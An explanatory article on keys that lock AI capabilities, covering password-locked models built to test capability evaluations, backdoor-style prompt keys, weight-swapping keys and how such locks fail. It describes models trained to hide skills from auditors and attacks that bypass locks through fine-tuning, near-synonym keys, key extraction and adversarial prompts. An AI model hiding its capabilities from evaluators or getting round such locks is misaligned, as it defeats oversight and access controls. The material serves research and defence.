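# What happens when the key to a locked AI capability leaks

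## Locked capabilities, keys and the assumption that secrets leak

A locked capability is something an AI model can do only for people who hold a secret, called the key. Without the key, the model performs poorly at the task or shows no sign of having learned it. The mechanism that withholds the ability is called the lock. A developer might want a lock to publish one model for everyone while reserving part of it for vetted users. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives advanced virology and knowledge drawn from licensed data as examples of what the reserved part might hold.

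*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) describes a lock of this kind on a coding model. The researchers trained a DeepSeek model with about seven billion parameters to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, unless the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" appeared both before and after the programming problem. With the password, the model wrote code at its own, much higher standard. A tester who did not know the password would have measured roughly the smaller model's skill. The sentence gives no help with programming, and other passwords produced nearly the same results, so the wording matters only because the model was trained to respond to it.

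They built the model to test auditing methods, not to guard anything. *Password-locked models*, an earlier post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives two reasons for studying such models: to see how well capability tests work on models that "aren't trying", and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do. Greenblatt and colleagues put no special effort into making their locks resist clever prompts, and they note that a developer who wanted to hide a capability might add defences against further training. Their results are therefore evidence about simple locks, and a determined engineer could presumably build one that is harder to break.

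A password-locked model closely resembles a model with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour trained into the model that appears in response to a particular input, called the trigger. Research on backdoors mostly concerns triggers that release behaviour the developer wants to prevent, whereas the trigger in a password-locked model releases an ability the tester wants to find.

### What is in the file

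A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. To answer a prompt, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking the developer.

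Many companies therefore keep the file on their own servers and let customers send prompts over the internet. Others release open-weight models, publishing the file so that anyone can download, run and modify it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. After the company updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot roll back its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in this way. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when the paper was written, and if OpenAI stopped offering the file, existing copies would still work. Users can also switch off any filter that a developer ships with open weights.

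Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples, which shifts its weights and makes its output more like those examples. Greenblatt and colleagues used fine-tuning to install their lock, and anyone with the weights can use it to change the model again. People already share thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues write that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough examples and enough training, so a defender can only hope to make the work laborious.

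Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged by training an adapter, a small set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour and that a user can attach or remove. In LoRA, a common adapter design, the original table of weights W stays fixed and training produces two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to W, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4 per cent as many.

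A developer can reserve a capability by publishing the base model and giving an adapter only to authorised users. The secret is then the learned material, which the public file never contained. El Feghali and colleagues object that the developer must distribute learned parameters securely, which becomes harder as models and access levels multiply. In their alternative, the key is a list of the positions of published weights to swap with one another. They trained a model with 180 million parameters this way on 400 invented facts. It recalled all 400 with the key and none without it, although the key contains no facts.

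These examples include two kinds of key. A prompt key is text in the model's input, like the sentence about the special problem. A weight key changes the parameters by rearranging them or restoring missing values.

### Possessing a capability and exhibiting it

The coding model makes it unclear what it means to say that a model can do something. Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it, though only informally, because they know of no rigorous account. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For translating single words from French to English, they count asking the model to act as a professional translator as a reasonable prompt, but not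 pasting in a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the translations.

A capability is *hidden* from an auditor when some prompt would elicit it but the auditor does not know that prompt. Failed tests therefore cannot establish that a model lacks an ability, because an untried prompt might elicit it.

A lock changes only the skill a model shows. Without its password, the locked coding model performs like a much smaller model but still has the larger model's skill. Removing a capability would be a different and harder task.

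The definition covers only prompts, and Greenblatt and colleagues say that it leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily draw out. That makes it too narrow for open weights, which an outsider can change as freely as the prompt. It also fits weight keys badly. If no prompt can draw the 400 facts out of the published arrangement of El Feghali's model, then on a strict reading that arrangement lacks them, even though a short list of swaps produces every one. A natural extension is to count reasonable changes to the weights as well as reasonable prompts, and to apply the dictionary test to both. A list of positions passes because it contains none of the facts, while an adapter trained on the facts fails because it supplies them. Fine-tuning falls between the two. Ten worked examples can hardly teach a model to program, so if ten are enough, the model already had the skill. After a hundred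 thousand, it would be hard to tell whether the training had uncovered the skill or taught it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. It comes from the second of six requirements for army ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out in 1883. In the English translation that Gantmann and Akhawe reproduce in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". By secrecy Kerckhoffs meant keeping the material part of the system secret, such as tables, codebooks and machines, and not the key. He reasoned that if many officers carry a secret codebook, they could lose one in any engagement, even if all of them are honest.

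His less famous third requirement is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people often forget the part about changing the key. It belongs with the principle, though, because publishing the method is tolerable only if people can replace a lost key. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), gives a similar reason why keys are better secrets than methods. People can easily use different keys at different times and places, which limits the effect of losing one. If they generate keys at random, they can also calculate how long guessing would take, since a random 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. They can't calculate this for an English sentence that a researcher made up.

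Under this principle, a model lock must keep the capability out of reach even from an attacker who has the weights, the training method and a list of the locked tasks. This is a realistic assumption for open weights, since the attacker does have the file. The standard is hard to meet because the file of a password-locked model contains the capability in working order, along with a learned rule about when to use it. A message protected by good encryption, by contrast, is useless without the key.

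### Planning to lose the key

The principle concerns an opponent who lacks the key, but security engineers also plan for one who has it. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, observe that breaking into a system to take a key may take less time and money than attacking the cryptography itself. They list the number of copies of a key and staff turnover as reasons to shorten the key's life. They call an undetected compromise the worst kind and advise designing systems so that one compromised key exposes as little data as possible.

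How much a leaked secret exposes depends on what it opens and for how long. A leaked encryption key opens everything encrypted with it, before or after the leak, which is why the guide limits how long each key may be used (one to three years at most, for example, for a private key that signs documents). For a locked model, the exposure depends on which abilities the key unlocks and how many copies of the model accept it, so a single leak unlocks every downloaded copy if they all accept the same key.

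Engineers limit the damage from leaks in two ways. Rotation means replacing a key with a new one, on a schedule or after a leak; NIST lists the equivalent for communications-security material as its "scheduled or unscheduled replacement". Revocation means making an issued key stop working. NIST's glossary defines *key revocation* more narrowly, as a process that makes a notice available to those affected, telling them to take the key out of use early. The notice works only if someone acts on it. A server can check a list of revoked keys and refuse anyone using one, and a correspondent can stop trusting messages under the old key, but a model running on a stranger's computer doesn't check a list.

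Rotating keys is difficult even when all parties cooperate. Kerckhoffs thought the freedom to change keys was essential, but he called it a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on during a long campaign. Barker and Barker warn that changing keys more often can increase the risk of exposure when people distribute them by hand, and that replacing keys across many scattered holders can be very expensive.

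### Four situations

Whether an owner can repair a lock therefore depends on who controls the weights as well as on who knows the key.

| | Key still secret | Key leaked |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner holds the weights** | The stake is whether people who can reach the model only through the owner's service can get past the lock. | The stake is how much use outsiders make of the capability before the owner notices and changes the key or blocks them. |
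| **Weights are public** | The stake is whether the lock can withstand people who are free to inspect, alter and retrain the model. | The stake is the capability itself in every existing copy, because the owner can no longer change the lock on any of them. |

A model moves from the upper row to the lower when its weights are published or stolen, and it can't move back. It moves from left to right when its key leaks, though in the upper row the owner can reverse this by issuing a new key. The rows are not completely separate, because some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers, which gives outsiders part of the power they would have with public weights.

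Watermark keys differ from keys that unlock capabilities because they protect the detection of a model's output. A watermark is a statistical signal in that output, and its key lets someone detect it. If the key leaks, the model gains no ability, but people may lose a reason to trust the detector.

### Three ways for a lock to fail

An attacker who has the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model, can remove the lock by training, without the key. For tasks with long written answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance by training on a single good demonstration. Changing the password does not prevent this, because a new password on a lock of the same design would be vulnerable to the same training.

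An attacker can instead try to recover the key from the model. Training has made the weights respond to one particular sentence or arrangement, so they may carry some trace of it. Someone with a copy of the weights can run as many searches as their hardware allows without the owner seeing any of them. An attacker who finds the key has the same secret that authorised users hold, and can pass it on to people who could not have carried out the search.

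A person who holds the key can also disclose it by selling it, posting it, storing it carelessly or taking it to another job. This requires no skill in machine learning, and a lock that resists both retraining and search does not protect against it. The risk grows with the number of holders, but restricting the key to very few holders also limits how many people can use the capability.

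## Passwords typed into the prompt

Installing a prompt key takes nothing more than fine-tuning on suitably arranged examples. Greenblatt and colleagues begin with two models that answer the same problems at different standards. For coding, the strong one is the DeepSeek model after further training on answers from GPT-4. The weak one is Pythia-1B, which they first train on the strong model's answers, because otherwise it often makes no real attempt at the problem. They then take a fresh copy of the original DeepSeek model and fine-tune it on this set of examples:

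$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) \mid y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \cup \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y) \mid y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

Each example pairs an input x with the answer y that the model should learn to give. In the first half, x is a plain programming problem and y is sampled from the weak model. In the second half, the password (pwd) appears before and after the problem, and y comes from the strong model.

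Suppose the problem asks for a program that prints the largest number in a list. Without the password, the target answer might be a program that starts its running maximum at zero, which fails when every number is negative. With the password, the target is a correct program, which starts from the first number in the list. Training adjusts the weights to make each target answer more probable given its input. Because the two inputs differ only in the password, the model can fit both answers only by making its output depend on the password.

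A model trained on exactly the examples in the formula could learn to write good code after any odd sentence, so Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password into 80 per cent of the weak examples and no password into the rest. The wrong passwords include "Password: 1234", "Swordfish are the best fish.", chess openings and random identifiers.

They also tried giving each subject its own password, but these locks worked less well. The models showed more skill without the password and less with it than under the other locks, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart, as with mathematics problems sorted by difficulty. This matters little for testing capability evaluations, the method's original purpose, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to sell or restrict abilities one at a time.

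### From test instrument to access control

Several groups have since proposed much the same training as a way to control who can use which capabilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, want a model that discusses prescription drugs with a licensed doctor but not with the general public. Their key is a string of ten tokens (words or word fragments) drawn at random from the model's fixed vocabulary, and it looks like gibberish in several alphabets. The authorised user puts it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question.

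They train the model on preferences between two answers, a detailed one and a refusal. With the key present, the detailed answer is the preferred one; without it, the refusal is. For a guarded question x and key k, the quantity that training reduces is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{f(y_w \mid k, x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid k, x)} - \beta \log \frac{f(y_l \mid k, x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid k, x)}\right)$$

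where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, f the probability that the model now gives an answer and f_ref the probability it gave before this training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Liu and colleagues tested this on questions from an online medical forum and on facts about invented authors, which they first taught the model. They report the outcome without the key simply as "refusal". But the precision and recall they publish for the invented authors imply that, without the key, the Llama 3 model gave detailed answers to about 43 of 400 guarded questions, and the smaller Llama 2 model to about 69. Some of those answers may have been wrong. On the medical questions, the locked Llama 3 model answered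 only about one in 200 in detail without the key.

Tang and co-authors (2024) train the model to refuse every instruction that lacks a key prompt, rather than only those on a chosen subject. In *LOCKET*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) built a comparable lock by combining Greenblatt's method with trained refusals, to test how well it would serve a company that sells features separately. When they locked only mathematics, the model's mathematics score fell to zero, as intended, but its summarising also got worse. When they locked mathematics and database queries together, the model still scored 0.35 on mathematics, against 0.40 with no lock, apparently because training the second refusal had undone much of the first.

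*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to protect a model that a company has paid a provider to fine-tune on private data, in case someone leaks the account credential that lets software call it. The method adds a second secret, a wake phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!". It puts the phrase in front of 90 per cent of the training questions and keeps their correct answers. It leaves the other 10 per cent of questions unchanged and replaces their answers with "Sorry, I don't know."

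The lock worked well on most of the models tested, though not evenly. Without the phrase, GPT-4o mini answered 1 per cent of multiple-choice questions but 19 per cent of medical dialogue questions. The lock can also make a model less accurate. Mistral's accuracy on one set of English questions was 51 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 36 per cent after fine-tuning with the lock, even when the phrase was supplied.

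Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, combines a password lock trained into the model with a step on the server. General questions, code and mathematics have separate keys, which are ordinary strings. Training teaches the model to answer when the key is present and to produce a short block marker when it isn't. The server also intervenes just before the model's last step, which converts its internal numbers into scores for the next token. If a request has no key, the server shuffles those numbers, flips some of their signs and reflects them. If it has the right key, an inverse operation restores them. The shuffle depends on a secret held by the server and on a fresh random number for each request, so seeing one scrambled result gives little help with the next.

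In Khan's tests, the right key unlocked its subject in 91 to 96 per cent of prompts, and a wrong key unlocked a subject in at most 10 per cent. The tests were small, with about 20 items per task. The added code slowed the models by about 40 per cent. In normal service the scrambling hardly matters, because the server returns the block marker without running the model when a key is missing. Khan says the scheme fails if someone can bypass the added code or obtain the server's secret, and doesn't offer it as "cryptographic secrecy".

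| Scheme and test | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: medical questions, Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 graded the answers 92.5 (91.8 after ordinary fine-tuning) | Refusal, with about 1 in 200 answered |
| Liu and colleagues: invented authors, Llama 3 8B | Overlap with the true answers of 0.976 | Refusal, with about 43 in 400 answered |
| Su and colleagues: multiple choice, GPT-4o mini | 98% answered, 77% accuracy | 1% answered |
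| Su and colleagues: medical dialogue, GPT-4o mini | 98.5% answered | 19.5% answered |
| Khan: summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Overlap with reference summaries of 0.257 | 0.000 |
| Khan: predicting ordinary text, Llama 3.2 3B | Perplexity of 31, about as uncertain as a choice among 31 equally likely tokens | Perplexity of 1.25 million |

A newer design recognises the key outside the main model. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) adds the key as a single new token to a private copy of the vocabulary. A small separate network uses the first position of the prompt to select one of two adapters, one trained on an organisation's raw documents and the other on a version with personal details masked. Nothing typed after the first position can change the choice, because the model computes its internal state at each position only from that position and the ones before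 it. The network always selected the right adapter in the paper's tests, but the paper considers only an attacker who can do no more than send prompts. Someone who obtained the file of the adapter trained on raw documents could attach it directly, without the network or the key.

### The owner's backdoor

In an ordinary backdoor attack, an attacker adds examples to a model's training data that pair a trigger with bad behaviour, and leaves the other examples unchanged. To make a password lock, the owner instead trains the model to give good answers when the trigger is present and poor answers or refusals when it is absent. The training procedure is otherwise the same.

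The people who build these locks acknowledge the resemblance to backdoors. Liu and colleagues designed their key "as a backdoor trigger". Su and colleagues compare their method to data poisoning, except that the examples carrying the trigger have the correct answers. He and colleagues describe all such methods as using a trigger as a credential.

This makes a prompt key different from a website password. A well-run website stores a scrambled version of the password, scrambles whatever the visitor types and checks whether the two match exactly. One wrong letter produces a completely different scrambled version. A locked model converts the whole prompt into numbers and passes them through the same layers it uses for everything else, with no separate check for the key. The key's effect on those calculations pushes the output towards one kind of answer. Training rewards the model for separating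 the key from the decoys it has seen, but its response to any other string depends on how it generalises.

The trigger can be a general feature of the input, such as its language, instead of a specific string. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models whose mathematical ability depended on whether the problem was in English with the usual notation or in Spanish with a plainer one. Fine-tuning unlocked these models as easily as the ones with a literal password. A trained lock responds to whatever feature of the input separated the two sets of training examples, which may not be exactly the feature the owner intended.

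### Guessing ten tokens

On paper, a random key of the kind Liu and colleagues use is very strong. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each position has 128,000 possible values, which is about 2 to the power 17. Ten independent positions give

$$128{,}000^{10} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{51} \approx 2^{170}$$

or about 170 bits. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all would take more than 10^34 years. A vocabulary of 32,000 would still give about 150 bits, so blind guessing is hopeless either way.

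The calculation assumes that the owner chose the key at random, that only the exact key works, and that an attacker learns nothing from a failed guess except that it failed. With a trained lock, any of these assumptions could be wrong.

A wake phrase built from a product's name is not random, and Su and colleagues show that an attacker needn't guess it exactly either. When they locked a model with the word "Vivid", the words "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" each unlocked it for practically every question. Words with no close connection worked less reliably: "Spark" for 33 per cent of questions and "Echo" for 17 per cent. A string of gibberish worked for 3.5 per cent. The coined name "SylphicMind" was much harder to replace with another word, but "EtherealMind" still worked for 99.8 per cent of questions, while "AiryIntellect" almost never did. Su and colleagues conclude that coined words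 are the safer choice, which seems right, if incomplete. They also point out that repeated guessing produces a conspicuous number of refusals, though this helps only if somebody is watching the requests.

Random tokens have no synonyms, so Liu's keys may well be stricter, but the evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and each model refused every time. They conclude that only an exact match works. With no successes in thirty attempts, however, up to one in ten random keys could still work, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The test also doesn't cover near misses, since a random key will almost never share nine of its ten tokens with the real one.

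The third assumption is the weakest once an attacker has the weights. Besides seeing whether the model answers or refuses, the attacker can read its exact probabilities and calculate how small changes to the input would shift them. If a partly correct key changed those probabilities even slightly, the attacker could work on one position at a time. In the extreme case, where each token could be tested separately, the search would need at most 10 × 128,000 trials, or 1.28 million, and the same key would provide about 20 bits of security. The length of the key doesn't determine how much a real model reveals about partly correct guesses, so this has to be measured by experiment. He and colleagues assume that passwords can be extracted from the weights.

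An attacker may not need the key. When He and colleagues ran automated searches for adversarial prompts against their password lock, the model failed to refuse in 12 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the locked feature and the kind of attack. Most of the rates were above 50 per cent, but the researchers counted any reply without refusal words as a success, so some of those replies may have been useless. A longer key would not stop these attacks, because none of the prompts contained the key.

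### What leaks when a prompt key leaks

A leaked prompt key is a short piece of text, so anyone who has it can paste it into a message, photograph it or read it out over the phone. Liu and colleagues train one fixed key into the model, so the same ten tokens unlock every copy of those weights.

The text of a leaked password does not show who leaked it, so if a thousand doctors share one, a copy posted on a forum could have come from any of them. An owner who runs the model as a service can at least see which accounts send the password, but only the user sees prompts typed into a downloaded copy. Shaaban and Elmahallawy exclude misuse by authorised insiders from the scope of their scheme because it looks the same as legitimate use.

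Prompt keys are also hard to keep secret. The holder has to supply the key in readable form every time. In practice, that means storing it in an application's settings, where colleagues and contractors may see it, and sending it to the machine that runs the model, which may keep logs.

Su and colleagues suggest that even a leaked wake phrase would prevent a thief from building a rival service, because the thief would have to keep invoking the real owner's name. But the thief's software can add "Hey! SylphicMind!" to each request before passing it on, and customers would never see it.

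## Keys that rearrange or complete the weights

An operator uses a weight key only when loading the model, so the key, unlike a prompt key, doesn't appear in prompts or request logs. A hospital could give it to the administrator who sets up the server instead of to every doctor.

El Feghali and colleagues, whose key is a list of positions to swap, call their design Tiered Language Models.

### What the key moves

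Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. As a transformer processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. Most of these additions come from attention heads and neurons. An attention head collects information from earlier tokens. A neuron calculates one number from the token's list, multiplies a fixed pattern by it, and adds the result to the list.

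Each entry in the key names two heads, or two neurons, in different layers, and applying the entry swaps all their weights. The parameters that move, which El Feghali and colleagues call the tier parameters, make up about 5 per cent of the model's parameters in most of the experiments.

*TLM-70M*, one of the eight model sizes McGill-NLP has released, has 16 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. Its key covers 5 per cent of both, or about 10 of the 192 heads and 2,460 of the 49,152 neurons. Each entry in the key swaps two heads or two neurons, so applying the key a second time restores the original file exactly.

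A toy network with three layers and one neuron in each shows why position matters. The running list is a single number h, and each neuron changes it according to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + v \cdot \max(0,\; u h + b)$$

where u is the weight the neuron uses to read h, b is a constant called the bias, and v is the weight it uses to write its result back.

| Layer | Neuron | u | b | v | Effect on a positive number |
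|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 3 | 1 | Adds 3 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | Doubles it |
| 3 | C | 0 | 1 | −1 | Subtracts 1 |

With the input 5, the public arrangement produces 8, then 16, then 15. If the key is "exchange A and B", applying it makes the network double before it adds. The same input now produces 10, then 13, then 12, although both arrangements use the same nine numbers.

### Training one file to work in two arrangements

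Swapping parts of a finished model damages it. El Feghali and colleagues found that swapping 5 per cent of the parameters in Qwen-3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion, cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 74.7 to 50.8 per cent. The developer must therefore choose a random key before training starts and train the model to work in both arrangements.

The first stage is ordinary pretraining on public text, except that the computer predicts each passage twice, once in each arrangement. Training normally calculates a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and rate at which the prediction error changes as that weight changes. Here the tier parameters S and the remaining 95 per cent follow different rules:

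$$g_S = \nabla_S\, \ell_K \qquad\qquad g_{\text{rest}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla_{\text{rest}}\, \ell_{\text{pub}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla_{\text{rest}}\, \ell_K$$

ℓ_K is the error in the keyed arrangement, and ℓ_pub is the error in the public one. Training updates the tier parameters using only ℓ_K and all other parameters using both errors.

In the toy network, A and B are the tier parameters. Suppose the right answer for the input 5 is 14. The keyed arrangement gives 12, and training could correct it by raising A's bias from 3 to 5. The same change moves the public answer from 15 to 19, further from the target. Under the rule above, training never adjusts A or B to correct that public error, so only C can reduce it. One neuron can't serve both arrangements, but in a real model 95 per cent of the parameters are available to do so. The public arrangement comes to depend less on the tier parameters,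 which matters because the next stage rewrites them.

That second stage is private fine-tuning. The developer freezes everything outside S and trains the tier parameters on the private data, always in the keyed arrangement. The same weights also sit in the public model, in their unswapped places, so the training needs a restraint:

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \ell_K^{\text{private}} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{pub}}^{\text{before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{pub}}^{\text{now}}\right)$$

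The KL term compares the public model's next-token probabilities on public text with those it gave before this stage. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. El Feghali and colleagues set β, the weight of this penalty, to 0.1.

The toy network shows that such changes can exist. If training sets A's bias to 27 and B's writing weight to −0.5, the keyed answer for the input 5 rises from 12 to 28.5, while the public answer remains 15. But for the input 6, the public answer changes from 17 to 15.5. A real model must keep its public behaviour steady over a vast range of text, and it has millions of adjustable numbers to do this with. There is still a trade-off. With a smaller β, the keyed arrangement learned Spanish better, but the model's behaviour on public text changed more.

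The penalty requires keeping a frozen copy of the earlier model in memory. To avoid this, El Feghali and colleagues also tried mixing public text into the fine-tuning instead. With a single key, this worked about as well, although it preserved the model's public behaviour slightly less faithfully. With several keys, it was less reliable at preserving abilities the model had already learned.

### What the key unlocked

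El Feghali and colleagues experimented on models with 180 million and 650 million parameters, which are far too small for the virology the design is supposed to guard. As stand-ins, they used a language, a general skill and a set of facts.

In the language experiment, they pretrained the larger model on English and then fine-tuned its keyed arrangement on four billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed arrangement's prediction error on Spanish fell steadily and its English held up, while the public arrangement did not improve in Spanish. Given the opening "La capital de España es", the keyed model continued in grammatical Spanish that the capital is one of the cities in the province of Madrid. The public model continued "es" as if it were the start of "español" and then repeated itself. A Portuguese experiment gave much the same results.

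The skill was following instructions, which a model trained only to continue text does badly. After fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions and answers, the keyed arrangement of the larger model won more than 85 per cent of comparisons judged by another language model, and the public arrangement won about 15 per cent. The keyed arrangement's win rate began near 50 per cent, and the two final figures add up to roughly 100, which suggests that the judge was comparing the two arrangements with each other. If so, the result shows a wide gap between them but not how good the keyed model is by any outside standard. When asked to describe the winning play in a championship game, the keyed model wrote coherent football commentary, while the public model repeated "The pass is a touchdown pass."

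The 400 facts that the smaller model recalled only with its key came from made-up biographies, each giving a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. The researchers wrote every biography in all 24 possible orders of its four sentences, so that the order would provide no clues, and avoided round salaries, which a model might guess. In the test, the model received three of a biography's sentences and had to complete the fourth.

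The factual test gave the clearest of the three results, because an answer about an invented salary is either right or wrong and the model can't have learned the salary from public text. But the evidence is narrow, since reciting biographies is very different from planning an experiment. A public model with good general knowledge of biology might do much of the reserved work without the private material. El Feghali and colleagues also say that larger models may show new kinds of interference or leakage between the arrangements.

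### The price of a second arrangement

Running every training step in both arrangements roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining. El Feghali and colleagues found that they could run the keyed pass on only one step in twenty, which adds about 5 per cent. In their comparison on the 180-million-parameter model, less frequent keyed training made the keyed arrangement somewhat worse at English, but the difference nearly disappeared after fine-tuning on Spanish. Their main results come from models that they trained in both arrangements at every step, so less frequent keyed training has had less testing.

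The public model needed about 6 per cent more training steps than a conventional model of the same design to reach the same prediction error. If the two overheads simply multiply, a developer would need about 11 per cent more computing to produce an equally good public model with a lock in it. For a large model that would be expensive, though less expensive than training a second one.

The key itself is tiny. Its minimum size depends on how many different keys are possible. With N positions and k exchanges, the count is

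$$M(N, k) = \frac{N!}{(N - 2k)!\; 2^k\; k!}$$

and a file needs log₂ M bits to identify one of them. In the toy network N is 3 and k is 1, so there are only three possible keys: A with B, A with C, or B with C. The formula allows exchanges within a layer, which real keys don't use, so it slightly overstates the size. El Feghali and colleagues calculated the heads and neurons separately, added the results and compared the total with a LoRA adapter holding 1 per cent as many parameters as the model. They chose that size because such an adapter learned Spanish about as well as the keyed 180-million-parameter model.

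| Parameters in the model | Key covering 5% | Adapter of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 5.85 KiB | 3 MiB |
| 650 million | 12.71 KiB | 11 MiB |
| 1 billion | 16.70 KiB | 16 MiB |
| 100 billion | 265.58 KiB | 1.9 GiB |
| 200 billion | 539.06 KiB | 3.7 GiB |

The figures for models with a billion or more parameters are projections, since nobody has trained a tiered model that large. The researchers' own key files are also bigger, because they list each exchange as ordinary text. Even so, a key for a 100-billion-parameter model would be about the size of a small digital photo.

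On one data-centre processor, applying a key took about a millisecond for the 180-million-parameter model and 41 milliseconds for a 30-billion-parameter model. This delay matters little to someone who unlocks a private copy once, but a company serving both groups of users from one copy would have to switch back and forth. El Feghali and colleagues suggest that the company could instead leave the weights in place and use the key as an index when reading them.

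### Several levels of access

The same method can create a hierarchy. El Feghali and colleagues trained a 180-million-parameter model with three keys, each covering a different 5 per cent of the parameters. The first key unlocked German, the first and second together added Turkish, and all three together added Spanish. During pretraining, the keyed pass rotated among these three combinations. They then fine-tuned the model on one language at a time, with a further penalty on changes to the languages it had already learned.

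The model learned each language without losing the earlier ones. Its prediction error on public text varied by less than 0.005 nats (the usual unit for this error), which is negligible.

The arrangement suits an organisation with ranked clearances. It is less suitable for a company whose customers each want a different feature, because access to Spanish includes German and Turkish. Leaks from people with the highest clearance also do the most damage. Someone cleared for Spanish needs all three keys, so a leak from that person exposes every level, while a leak from someone cleared only for German exposes one.

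### Keys that hold the missing values

Another family of weight keys grew out of efforts to stop people stealing image classifiers. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2021) give two reasons not to encrypt the whole model file: encrypting and decrypting millions of parameters takes a lot of computing, and the model can be stolen once a user has decrypted it. Their method instead uses a key to permute the intermediate results that pass between layers. A network they trained this way sorted small photographs into ten classes with about 95 per cent accuracy with the right key, and about 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, with a wrong one.

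Their first objection is much weaker now, since ordinary processors have special circuits for encryption and can decrypt several gigabytes a second. The objection that the decrypted model can be stolen also applies to every weight key.

*AdvParams* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) aims to ruin a network by changing as few weights as possible. The method finds the weight that most affects the classifier's error, changes it to increase that error, and repeats until the network stops working. The key records the position of each altered weight and the amount added to it. As few as 23 changes were enough. On one set of photographs, accuracy fell from about 92 per cent to 10.86 per cent. The sample key in the paper has only four entries, such as (131, 0.183) for the second layer.

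*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses an automated search to choose which weights to corrupt. Corrupting 275 out of more than 11 million was enough to reduce a common image classifier to guessing. The search picks only weights whose original values lie close to one constant, so the key can store their positions and that constant instead of a separate value for each corrupted weight. The restored network works practically as well as before. CoreLocker (2024) disables whole channels, which are groups of weights that each produce one intermediate result, and its key restores them.

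Several of the researchers behind CoreLocker went on to develop AdaLoc. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, define its key as

$$\kappa = \{(i, v_i) \mid i \in S\}$$

where S is the set of protected positions and v_i is the value that belongs at position i. To make the lock, a program adds up the absolute sizes of the weights in each neuron, or in each filter of an image network, and ranks the totals within each layer. It copies the top 5 per cent into the key and writes zeros in their place. Unlocking puts the values back. The lock needs no training or data, so an owner can apply it to a finished model in a single pass.

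Wang and colleagues report that the accuracy of two models fell to about what guessing would give. A vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, fell from 81.4 to 1.2 per cent on a test with 100 classes, and the language model BERT fell from 87.2 to 25.3 per cent when sorting news articles into four.

They also offer a mathematical argument for why this works. In a simplified network, removing the largest 5 per cent of weights from each of L layers multiplies an upper bound on the variance of the output by at most 0.95^L, so the output of a deep network should become nearly constant. But the bound is loose. With twelve layers it still allows 54 per cent of the original variance, which could leave a usable model, so the case for the lock rests on the experiments.

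AdaLoc is no stronger than its predecessors on a model that nobody updates. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a large image network trained to read handwritten digits, which got 98.29 per cent right when unlocked. Without the key, it scored 10.00 per cent under AdaLoc, CoreLocker and Zhou and colleagues' method, and 10.62 per cent under Xue and colleagues' method. AdaLoc's advantage is that the owner can update the model by retraining only the weights in the key, so customers can keep the locked file they already have.

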